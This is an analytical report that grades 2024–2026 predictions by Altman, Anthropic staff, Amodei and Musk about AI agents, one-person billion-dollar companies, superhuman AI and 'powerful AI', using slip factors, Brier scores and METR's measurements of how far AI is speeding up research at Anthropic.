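The best-known negative verdict is *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* (2026) by Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology. Newport took Altman to mean that people would assign projects to an agent much as they would to a human employee, and he concluded that "none of that ended up happening". The agents companies released were nowhere near ready to take over major parts of people's jobs, and no occupation besides programming got an equivalent of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex.

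Part of his explanation is that office workers do most computer tasks by pointing and clicking, which is surprisingly hard for AI. Start-ups had begun building replicas of sites such as Gmail and United Airlines so that AI could learn how people move a cursor. Coding agents largely avoid this problem because they can work through text files and typed commands. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left the company, also thought the industry had been overpredicting, and he preferred the phrase "Decade of the Agent".

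AI Forecast Ledger also grades the claim as missed. Its heading for the entry, "AI agents join the workforce in 2025", leaves out Altman's "may", which turns a possibility into a definite prediction.

Manifold's *Is Sam Altman right that we will see AI agents materially change*, a small play-money market, set an even stricter test. It required either mass layoffs of knowledge workers that the major news networks attributed to AI, or growth of more than 5% in US total factor productivity, the output businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital. At one point traders put the chance at 10%. Productivity normally grows by around 1% a year, so meeting the second condition would take an economic upheaval, whereas Altman wrote only about "companies". The layoff condition could be met too easily, because a firm can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

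### The case for a partial hit

Newport accepts that coding agents worked, but he describes them as an achievement of "previous years" that gave the industry reason for optimism about 2025. Claude Code came out in February 2025, a month after Altman's post, so much of the progress Newport treats as background to the prediction happened during the year he was grading.

That progress was large. In a post on X that Fortune reported in January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said AI had written all of his code for more than two months, which means since November 2025 at the latest. He is not a typical user, but customers were also paying for AI coding tools. Glasp's *The Three-Person Unicorn*, an article on small AI-assisted companies, reports that Claude Code was earning about $2 billion a year by early 2026 and accounted for an estimated 4% of public commits on GitHub. The coding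 tool Cursor went from $100 million to more than $2 billion in annualised revenue in about twelve months, though some of its customers use it mainly for suggestions as they type.

Revenue shows that buyers wanted the tools, which is enough for "the first AI agents" to have joined one part of the workforce, but it doesn't show that the buyers produced more. The gains that Anthropic's employees reported in 2025 don't prove it either, because people judge their own productivity badly. In a trial that the research group METR published in July 2025, which Glasp summarises, 16 experienced programmers worked on large, mature codebases they knew well. They were 19% slower with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

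The METR trial used models from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the agents available that November. Chen and Stratton's broader study did find that agents made coding more productive, but slower code review offset some of the gain.

Defenders of Altman's claim are right that AI agents joined the workforce in programming in 2025, but Newport is right that they did not do so in office work generally. Neither side has measured the output of companies that year, so Altman's suggestion that agents might change it remains unproven. On balance, his prediction deserves a partial hit, because agents did join one occupation and he had said only that they "may".

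### How late were the agents?

At Davos in January 2026, a year after Weil's remarks, people were again talking about agents. One journalist wrote, in a report excerpted by OODA Loop, that 2026 would "actually be the year of agentic AI". Bill McDermott, chief executive of the software company ServiceNow, said he was already using agents to automate his IT department and had moved its employees to other work instead of laying them off.

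Errands like those Weil had described were becoming practical at about the same time, though not through ChatGPT. *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026) reported that people who had never written code were using Claude Code for jobs such as booking theatre tickets and filing taxes. OpenClaw, an agent that books flights, manages calendars and sends email, had appeared in November 2025. The programmer Peter Steinberger built it alone as a side project. Fanatical Futurist (2026) reports that more than 145,000 GitHub users had starred it within 60 days, which is a measure of interest and not of how often its bookings were correct.

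Large employers adopted coding agents well beyond the scale of a trial. By May 2026 the Latin American retailer Mercado Libre had 23,000 engineers using Claude Code, according to CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on AI productivity*. The clearest sign of higher output comes from Anthropic, whose research staff in March 2026 estimated a fourfold gain, and even half that would be significant. By November small businesses were also using agents for work other than coding, such as answering sales emails and monitoring finances, according to International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026).

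Agents still needed a lot of supervision in late 2026. Fortune reported in October that Anthropic considered human attention the bottleneck for people who run many agents at once. On Agents' Last Exam, a test built from real job tasks, the best agents passed only 2.6% of the hardest tier, according to a post by its creators on Backlist. The creators designed that tier to be difficult, so the figure shows where agents fail but doesn't measure how well they would do routine work.

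Altman's deadline was about 12 months away when he wrote, which gives these slip factors:

| Reading | When it happened | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|
| Some programmers hand agents most of their coding | By November 2025 | Below 1 |
| People who don't program use agents for errands | Around January 2026 | Just over 1 |
| Agents clearly raise output at one AI company | Between March and June 2026 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
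| Agents clearly raise the output of companies in general | Not shown by December 2026 | At least 1.9, if it has still not happened |

The third row relies on Anthropic staff's estimates of their own work, which have the usual weaknesses of self-reports. It is also the most favourable case available, since few companies have more skill with agents or more reason to use them.

### Virtual employees by April 2026

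Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, made a more specific forecast. Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away* (2025), published on 22 April, reported that the company expected AI "virtual employees" to begin operating on corporate networks within a year. Each would have its own memories, role in the company, account and password, and far more autonomy than the agents of the time. Clinton asked who would be responsible if an agent that had been running for a couple of weeks hacked the system its employer used for testing new code.

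The reporter paraphrased Clinton's forecast and quoted him directly on the security problems, so the forecast's wording may not reflect how confident he was. Nolan (2025) covered the same interview in *AI employees with 'memories' and company passwords are a year away*, but wrote in the summary that such employees "could be" a year away.

*Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised That Fully Autonomous Employees Would Be* (Wilkins, 2026) called the forecast "dead wrong" when the year was up, citing security failures, publicity stunts and a study arguing that agents could never be reliable. None of these shows how many companies had an AI employee of the kind Clinton described, and a handful would have been enough for such employees to "begin" appearing.

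Accounts and passwords are a poor test of Clinton's prediction, because the security company Okta was already selling software to manage non-human accounts two months before he made it. Autonomy is a better test, and Anthropic's own figures are evidence against his prediction. Claude led none of the company's model research and development in February 2026, two months before the deadline, and 26% of it by August. If Anthropic had no autonomous AI worker in its main line of business that February, few other companies are likely to have had one by April.

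The forecast therefore probably failed, though by less than "dead wrong" implies. If Claude's role in August 2026 is close enough to what Clinton had in mind, the slip factor is about 1.3. If a virtual employee must also have a lasting role of its own and work unsupervised for weeks, and none yet does, the slip factor is at least 1.6.

### A billion-dollar company with one person

Dario Amodei's forecast about one-person companies is unusual because he reportedly gave a probability. At an Anthropic conference in May 2025, Mike Krieger, then the company's chief product officer, asked him about a billion-dollar business run by one person with AI. According to Glasp, Amodei first said it would "certainly happen, as soon as next year", and later told reporters that the probability for 2026 was "probably more like 70 to 80 percent". He thought this was most likely in fields that depend little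 on human institutions, such as proprietary trading (trading with a firm's own money) and software developer tools.

The percentage should be treated with some caution because it comes from this secondhand account. The date is better supported. InfoQ (2026) reported that Amodei repeated the prediction at the company's conference in May 2026, and notes on the talk, daax-dev's *A Conversation with Dario Amodei & Daniela Amodei* (2026), quote him as saying that seven months were left and that this was "an eternity on the exponential". He said there had already been two-person companies worth $1 billion, and one person whose company was worth several hundred million.

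The most publicized candidate for a one-person billion-dollar company is Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online. Its founder, Matthew Gallagher, used AI to write software and advertising and to deal with customers. Marginal Revolution's *Sam Altman's prediction has come through* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Medvi had $401 million in sales in 2025 and was on course for $1.8 billion in 2026. The title refers to a remark from around the start of 2024, when Altman said that he and other technology chief executives had a betting pool on the first year there would be such a company. He was sure there would be one, but he didn't name a year.

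Medvi doesn't quite meet Amodei's test. Gallagher has hired his brother, so two people work there, although it has only one employee if the founder isn't counted. The $1.8 billion is projected sales, whereas a "billion-dollar company" normally means one worth that much. Medvi might well be worth more than $1 billion. PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here* (2026) puts its profit margin at nearly three times that of Hims and Hers, a larger rival with a margin of 5.5%. A 16% margin on $1.8 billion is about $290 million a year, so a buyer willing to pay four years' profit would value the company at more than $1 billion. However, no sale has set such a price.

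Hims and Hers had 2,442 employees and $2.4 billion in revenue, or about $1 million per employee, while Medvi's projected revenue is $900 million per employee. AI explains only part of the gap, because Gallagher outsourced what he couldn't do himself, and a payroll of two can leave out hundreds of people who work for suppliers.

Most one-person companies are far smaller. 凤凰网科技's *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, cites figures from the payments company Stripe showing that thousands of one-person businesses on its platform had revenue above $1 million. Their number doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the number above $10 million tripled. One founder, Ben Broca, expected $10 million in revenue in 2026 from a company he had started the previous December. He had raised $30 million from investors, and AI handled his email, customer questions and refunds. He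 was losing money on many customers because of what he paid to use Claude, until he switched to free Chinese models.

Growth at that rate supports Amodei's general idea but not necessarily his date. By May 2026, about 11 of the 19 months between his forecast and its deadline had passed. If the chance of success had been spread evenly over the period, a forecaster who began at 75% should by then have come down to a little over 40%:

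1 − 0.25^(8/19) ≈ 0.44

Amodei could answer that most of the probability fell in the final months because AI was improving quickly. He doesn't seem to have given a new percentage.

The claim stays open until 31 December 2026, and none of these companies clearly satisfies it. At 75%, the middle of his reported range, Amodei's Brier score will be 0.06 if the claim comes true and 0.56 if it doesn't. If he had stood by "certainly", which a grader might take as 99%, his score would be 0.98 if the claim didn't come true.

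## How have Elon Musk's dates for AI smarter than any human held up?

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, which now includes xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, a much bigger advance than AI coders or office agents. On the most natural reading of his words, that did not happen. His latest date for something similar is the end of 2027.

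### The dates and the definitions

| Date | Musk's words | Deadline | What AI has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2024 | "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | About the end of 2025 | Be smarter than any one person ("smarter" not defined) |
| 2025 | Digital superintelligence "may happen this year"; if not, "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Be "smarter than any human at anything" |
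| 17 September 2025 | xAI has "a chance of reaching AGI" with Grok 5 | None, apart from Grok 5's release | Reach AGI (not defined) |
| January 2026 | AI "might" be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and "no later than next year" | End of 2027 | Be smarter than any human (not defined) |
| 31 August 2026 | "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level" | End of 2027 | Outdo people at every task done on a computer |

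Musk made the first claim in a live audio conversation on X. Marcus transcribed it in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and Morris (2024) reported it on 9 April in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*. The superintelligence claim is in Taylor's list for 2025. The January 2026 statement comes from the World Economic Forum's transcript of an interview at Davos, and the August 2026 statement comes from a post on X that Marcus (2026) reproduced in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*.

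The definition changed along with the date. "Smarter than any human at anything" is a very strict test, because a single subject in which some person still does better would make the claim false. The August 2026 version is narrower, since it leaves out physical work, and easier to check, since it is about doing tasks rather than being smart. The Free Press Journal lists fields that Musk supposedly named, including coding, legal work and accounting, but it took them from a summary circulating on X. The post that Marcus reproduced contains no such list.

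The Grok 5 claim is much weaker than the others, since "a chance" could mean 10%, but The Independent reported Musk as claiming that the model "will reach" AGI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI* reported that Grok 5 was due by the end of 2025. SpaceX launched Grok 4.7 a year after Musk's post, according to Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026), so Grok 5 had apparently still not come out. Nobody can check whether Grok 5 is AGI until it is released. The release alone has a slip factor of at least 3.5, because it was about three and a half months away when Musk wrote and still had not happened twelve months later.

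Musk has moved his dates earlier at least once. In mid-2022 he said AGI would most likely exist by 2029, according to Wadhwa and Marcus in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Less than two years later he expected AI smarter than any human, a higher bar than AGI, by 2025. If both arrive in 2028, his older estimate will have been more accurate, although he had less evidence when he made it.

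He has also pushed back his date for AI smarter than all humans combined. In April 2024 he put it five years away, in 2029. Late that year he said it would "100%" happen by 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. At Davos in January 2026 he said 2030 or 2031. In an interview that July for The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he said it might happen within five years. He therefore placed it about as far away in mid-2026 as he had in early 2024.

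### How far the date has slipped

Musk's first claim allowed nearly 21 months. By early December 2026, 32 months had passed, so the slip factor is at least 1.5:

32 ÷ 20.8 ≈ 1.5

Musk now expects AI to become superhuman at the end of 2027. If it does, the slip factor will be about 2.2. In the 29 months between April 2024 and August 2026, he moved his predicted date 24 months later, so the predicted wait fell by only five months, from 21 to 16.

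A predicted date that keeps moving can be reasonable. Suppose a forecaster thinks a breakthrough that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening each month, and an even chance of happening within 21 months. After each month without a breakthrough, the forecaster should still say "21 months". On this view, the wait had about a 34% chance of lasting more than 32 months, so the miss would not be unusual. But such a forecaster could never say "next year for sure", because the chance of a breakthrough within even two full years would be only about 55%.

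### Why the claims count as one forecast

Musk's predictions concern roughly the same event, so their outcomes are not independent. If AI had surpassed every human at everything by December 2025, the later predictions would have been correct too. Until that happens, each deadline fails as it passes, and the number of misses depends largely on how often someone asks Musk for a prediction.

Counting the claims separately can also overstate his accuracy. Suppose AI passes every version of the test in mid-2027. The claims with deadlines in 2025 and 2026 would be misses, and the two with deadlines at the end of 2027 would be hits. Musk would have a 50% hit rate from a single event, and the rate would be higher if he had repeated the latest date more often.

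The mistake affects how much a listener trusts a speaker. For the listener who started with a 50% chance that a speaker is overconfident, one miss raised that chance to 59%. Three independent misses would raise it to about 74%, but three misses on the same event should leave it not much above 59%.

The 2025 claim adds only a higher level of confidence. If "probably" in April 2024 meant 65%, that miss has a Brier score of 0.42. If "for sure" means 99% and digital superintelligence does not appear by 31 December 2026, the score will be 0.98. A fair record would show one forecast that Musk postponed, and note that he became more certain after moving the date.

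### Was the first date really a miss?

Taylor graded a shorter version of the 2024 claim "mostly false", but added that "jagged capabilities make evaluation difficult". She uses "jagged" to mean that AI is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that people find easier. The verdict therefore depends on what "smarter" means.

Musk has a case if "smarter than any human" means better on average across all subjects, since no person is an expert in more than a few fields. In July 2025 a Google system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and general-purpose models could answer questions about law, medicine and programming in dozens of languages. But this reading doesn't fit his prediction well, because in April 2024, when he described such AI as still to come, models could already answer questions on more subjects than any person. Being the best at some things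 can't be enough either, since computers have beaten every human at chess for decades.

To count as a real prediction, Musk's forecast has to mean that AI would match or beat the best people at every kind of thinking. That reading also fits the definition he gave in 2025. By that test the forecast clearly failed, since AI agents in 2025 could struggle even with a drop-down menu.

AI came much closer to being smarter than any human in 2026, at least in some fields. In November, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 160 years. But even the best agents failed nearly all of the hardest job tasks in Agents' Last Exam, though some people do such work for a living.

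Marcus sees less progress than this. He wrote in September 2026 that AI still makes things up, cannot write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and had solved "approximately zero" of ten challenges he had set out at the end of 2024. That count looks too low. One challenge is to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and a reader of Taylor's list thought that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could probably do it. Taylor herself thought AI could perhaps pass the challenge on reading comprehension. These are opinions, not test results. But even if AI could do nine of the ten, failing the other one would disprove a claim about "anything".

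### Marcus's bets and Musk's defence

Marcus has repeatedly offered to bet against Musk's dates. In June 2022 Wadhwa and Marcus offered $500,000 against Musk's date of 2029. In April 2024 Marcus offered $1 million against the end of 2025, and Damion Hankejh, an investor, proposed raising it to $10 million. Marcus offered another $1 million against the 2027 date. He says Musk did not answer either of the million-dollar offers.

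Musk's silence is only weak evidence that he doubts his own dates, because $1 million is a tiny stake for him. He briefly became the world's first trillionaire in June 2026, and $1 million is to a trillionaire what ten cents is to someone with $100,000. The terms of a bet would have been more useful than the money, because the two men would have had to write down what counts as "smarter".

Marcus's wider complaint is that Musk "quietly" pushes his dates back and that most journalists repeat the new dates without checking the old ones. Musk mentioned no earlier date at Davos or in his August post, which supports the first point. Marcus goes too far in saying that moving the date was "essentially all" Musk did, because the new claim also uses a different definition. He also says Musk speaks with "absolute confidence", which fits "next year for sure" but not the April 2024 remark, which began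 with "My guess".

Musk has defended his outlook more than his dates. At Davos he said that for quality of life it is better to "err on the side of being an optimist and wrong" than to be a pessimist and right. That doesn't help anyone who has to plan around his deadlines. He told The Economist that people "don't realise that what I'm saying will come to pass", which is a claim that his predictions will come true, but not that they will do so on time.

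Musk gave a reason for the first date. In April 2024 he said that the amount of computing hardware dedicated to AI was growing at least tenfold a year, and perhaps tenfold every six to nine months. Even at the slower rate, it would have grown more than fiftyfold by the end of 2025. But he didn't say how much hardware it would take to make AI smarter than any human, so his date could have been wrong even if his growth rate was right.

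### Musk's other deadlines

The AI dates amount to one forecast, so better evidence about Musk's timing has to come from his many other predictions. At Tesla's annual meeting in 2018, shareholders asked him how reliable his timelines were, and one investor called them "Elon time". Fortune counted at least 30 predictions about product timing in that meeting alone (Wieczner, 2018).

In 2026 The New York Times reviewed more than 69,000 of Musk's posts and public comments from the previous 15 years and found 602 business goals with deadlines. According to NDTV, he met about 19% of them on time, and about 35% were late or never happened. Many of the others were hard to verify. Of the goals known to have been either met on time or missed, he met about 35% on time.

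His record also seems to have got worse. According to The Daily Beast's report on the same analysis, he fulfilled nearly three-quarters of the goals he announced in 2015 but fewer than half of those from 2020. Some of the later goals had not yet reached their target dates, so part of the decline may be temporary. The 602 goals are also not all independent, since Musk mentioned Mars targets 19 times. A chief executive may also set a goal to hurry his staff without believing they will meet it.

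More than 60 of the goals concerned self-driving cars and robotaxis, which Musk has been making predictions about for much longer than superhuman AI. In April 2019 he predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla opened a small service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with safety supervisors, and the fleet there appeared to be running without them by August 2026, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. Measured to that month, the slip factor is about 4.3, though the fleet was far smaller than he had promised. At Davos in January 2026 he called self-driving "essentially a solved problem" and said robotaxis would be "very, very widespread" in the US by the end of the year. By November Tesla was running them without supervisors in eight cities in Texas and Florida. In December the company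 announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles, which a million robotaxis would cover by driving ten miles each. That was at most about a twentieth of the distance covered by its rival Waymo, and Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted that the figure might include supervised driving. People who own ordinary Teslas still have to supervise the car while it drives.

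## Is "powerful AI" arriving by early 2027, as Anthropic predicted?

In March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The company uses the term for AI that matches or beats Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in a very large number of copies. No company had announced such a system by early December 2026, but the predicted period has several months left, so the prediction is still open.

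Anthropic has stated this prediction more confidently in some documents than in others. Amodei introduced the term "powerful AI" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, writing that it "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic wrote in recommendations to the White House science office that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". But in a blog post about the recommendations, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" and credited this expectation to Amodei's essay, although he had made a weaker claim. In a late 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt pointed out the discrepancy and proposed a way to test the prediction.

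Anthropic also told the White House that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt took this to imply perhaps an 80% chance by then, though he thought it could be consistent with only a 25% chance by early 2027. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly the same view. Apart from Clark and Amodei, Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic who expected powerful AI so early.

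Amodei has since given later dates. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further. He presented this as repeating what he wrote in 2024, but the same wait counted from 2026 gives a later date. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". (Scaling laws describe how AI improves predictably as developers add computing power.) That puts it between June 2027 and June 2028, and only the start of that range is close to "early 2027".

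The predicted date has therefore slipped, while Amodei's confidence has, if anything, grown. In October 2024 he thought powerful AI could arrive in one to two years at the earliest. Twenty months later he thought it would likely arrive in another one to two years if the scaling laws held.

### What powerful AI has to be able to do

Amodei repeated his six-part definition of "powerful AI" in January 2026. AI has come closest to meeting it in mathematics. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

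| Property | Evidence by December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis; Marcus denies that AI can write a prize-worthy novel | Met in mathematics, disputed overall |
| Does everything a person can do at a computer, with more skill than the most capable people | The best agents passed 2.6% of the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam | Not met |
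| Completes tasks lasting hours, days or weeks by itself | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August, under supervision | Met for hours, disputed for weeks |
| Controls tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Greenblatt left this out of his test | Unclear |
| Runs in millions of copies, at 10 to 100 times human speed | Companies serve huge numbers of users at once, and models write much faster than people | Probably met |
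| Copies work separately or together, as people do | Staff run many agents at once, but human attention limits how many | Partly met |

The requirement about computer work is the strictest. Amodei requires superior intelligence only in "most" fields, but he requires AI to beat the most capable people at all the tasks someone could do through a computer. Taken literally, that is as strict as Musk's "anything". Even a grader who ignored small gaps would have trouble overlooking the results on Agents' Last Exam.

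The requirement to work alone for weeks is ambiguous. Greenblatt couldn't tell whether Amodei meant tasks that would take a person weeks, or AI working unattended for weeks. The second could involve far more work, because AI works faster than people.

### A test with a deadline

To make the claim checkable, Greenblatt listed three kinds of work that powerful AI should be able to automate fully or almost fully:

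- AI research and development. AI would have to advance the field without human help, at least about as fast as it would advance with human labour.
- Remote scientific work. In most relevant fields, AI would have to do nearly all the research that people could do remotely for any one company or laboratory.
- Remote office work. AI would have to be able to do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do from a computer.

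This test measures what AI can do, not how many employers use it. There might not be enough computing power to automate every such job at once, though Greenblatt thought Amodei's description implied enough for perhaps a quarter of remote white-collar work in the United States. The prediction could also come true inside a company that kept its best model secret, but Greenblatt expected strong public evidence soon afterwards.

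He took "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year or, charitably, the first six. He would therefore call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously could not automate any of the three kinds of work at the start of July 2027. He treated AI research as the minimum, partly because employees of AI companies could easily judge it.

Anthropic gave no probability. Some of its statements sounded to Greenblatt like more than 50%, and others like a substantial chance of perhaps 25% or more. He assumed about 50%, and his own estimate was around 6%. If the prediction fails, his log score will be about 0.9 bits better than Anthropic's:

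log₂(0.94 ÷ 0.50) ≈ 0.9

If it comes true, Anthropic's score will be about 3.1 bits better than his:

log₂(0.50 ÷ 0.06) ≈ 3.1

Greenblatt said people shouldn't read too much into the failure of one prediction made with 50% confidence, but he thought Anthropic should admit the error and revise its views if that happened.

### Why Greenblatt gave it 6%

Greenblatt's main reason was that AI would have to improve much faster than its past trend. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a person. In late 2025 the trend pointed to a time horizon of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, or three hours at an 80% success rate. Powerful AI would have to reliably handle much longer projects.

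He also expected AI to do worse on ordinary tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks, which are easy to check. METR compares models with competent software engineers, but fully automating the work requires beating the best engineers at the hardest problems. A few skills that are hard to train could prevent full automation long after AI had mastered most of the job.

Automating engineering would not be enough either, because engineering is only one part of AI research. Greenblatt estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only around 70%. He thought powerful AI might still be one to four years away even after AI had fully automated engineering. A breakthrough could shorten that time, but he thought ones large enough to break the trend came about once a decade.

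He was most persuaded by the objection that AI could barely do software projects by itself 18 months earlier. The trend therefore rested on a short history, and companies had not yet tried very hard to train models for long tasks. So he gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers at AI companies more than ten times faster by the end of 2026.

### The checkpoints for 2026

Anthropic had published no intermediate predictions that Greenblatt knew of, apart from Amodei's about code, so he worked out what 2026 would have to look like if powerful AI were to arrive in March 2027. He started from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. By his reading, AI in the scenario reaches the level of powerful AI in September 2027. He judged that the real world in October 2025 was where the scenario had been in June 2025, 27 months before that point. Anthropic's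 date left only 17 months, so he shortened every interval to about 60% of its length:

17 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.6

| Checkpoint | Speed of research engineers | What AI can usually do | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times normal | A day's engineering work | Roughly met |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks' work | Speed disputed, task length not shown |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months' work | Speed disputed, task length probably not met |
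| December 2026 | No single figure | Nearly all research engineering, faster than people | Not met on public evidence |

A speed of "3 times" means AI is as useful to the company as having all its engineers work three times faster, including in meetings and design work.

In early March, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Greenblatt halved METR's figures to estimate performance on an AI company's own tasks, which would make the time horizon six hours, a little less than a working day. Despite the wide uncertainty, AI was well ahead of the trend Greenblatt had used. In January, Cotra had predicted that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were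 much too low. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, also found that coding agents had improved faster than they had expected.

Anthropic's staff reported speedups close to the March checkpoint. A LessWrong post by wunan quotes a summary of a company document in which heavy AI users reported a median twofold speedup. The discussion there was sceptical because programmers in METR's 2025 trial had misjudged how AI affected their speed. More recent models do seem to speed programmers up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), but controlled trials have become a less reliable way to measure the effect. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

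For June, the evidence on speed conflicts with the evidence on task length. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff estimated in March was probably too high, but it was above the checkpoint's "almost 3 times". Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer the gain from the eightfold rise in code per engineer. If engineers spend half their time on work other than coding, and every extra piece of code needs the same amount of that work, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise therefore means that AI also sped up the other work, or that much of the new code needed less thought. Kwa noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

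No comparable figure shows AI completing most two-week engineering tasks in June. METR was running out of hard enough tasks for its tests, as Greenblatt had warned it might. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also getting harder to measure.

The September checkpoint required AI to do roughly the job of a junior research engineer, with some management. Claude's 26% share of the lead role in August falls short of that, unless it was much better at engineering than at the rest of the work. Under the December checkpoint, research engineering would need almost no people, and there is no public sign that Anthropic had reached this point.

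Greenblatt himself underestimated AI progress in 2026. He expected December 2026 to look much like his March checkpoint, with engineers working about 1.75 times faster and AI completing tasks nearly a day long. Something close to that had happened by spring. Progress was faster than he expected but slower than Anthropic's date required. He had written that in this case he would move his dates earlier and Anthropic should probably move its dates later.

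### Twice the progress needs much more than twice the speed

Between August and October, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data on models, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

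They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

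The estimate is sensitive to the choice of method and data. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) noted that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Lorica also cautioned that tasks with clear answers may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

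METR's "twice as fast" describes how quickly the models improve, while the speeds in Greenblatt's checkpoints describe how quickly engineers work. In November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained why the second number must be much larger. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. Better methods must then arrive three times as fast to double the total:

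0.5 + (0.5 × 3) = 2

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't speed up, labour must rise by the square of the improvement, in this case ninefold:

√9 = 3

Cotra's own range was four to nine times. She then raised it to perhaps ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of about 12 times.

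Greenblatt's 1.75 was not close to METR's 2, because by the same arithmetic, progress would be only about 1.16 times as fast if all researchers worked 1.75 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so METR's result was a large surprise for him too.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speedup as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version called it plausible that the company had passed that level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that models from mid-July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

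The strongest objections to a tenfold gain in labour are in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), by the blogger Karthik Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. He calculated that if AI made researchers even seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of them to giving up its best models. He doubted that its researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, their median answer was a loss of 40% of headcount or 30% of computing power, which he translated into a speedup of about 1.3 times. But OpenAI had asked them to compare its best AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, so the gain over having no AI must be larger.

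Tadepalli also suggests that the faster progress could come from more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. If researchers become more productive, a sensible company will give them more computing power to test their ideas. Doubling the usual growth in this computing power could by itself speed up progress by a factor of about 1.24, according to a model Greenblatt built. The speedup from AI would then be real but considerably smaller than METR guessed.

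### What could decide the verdict in July 2027

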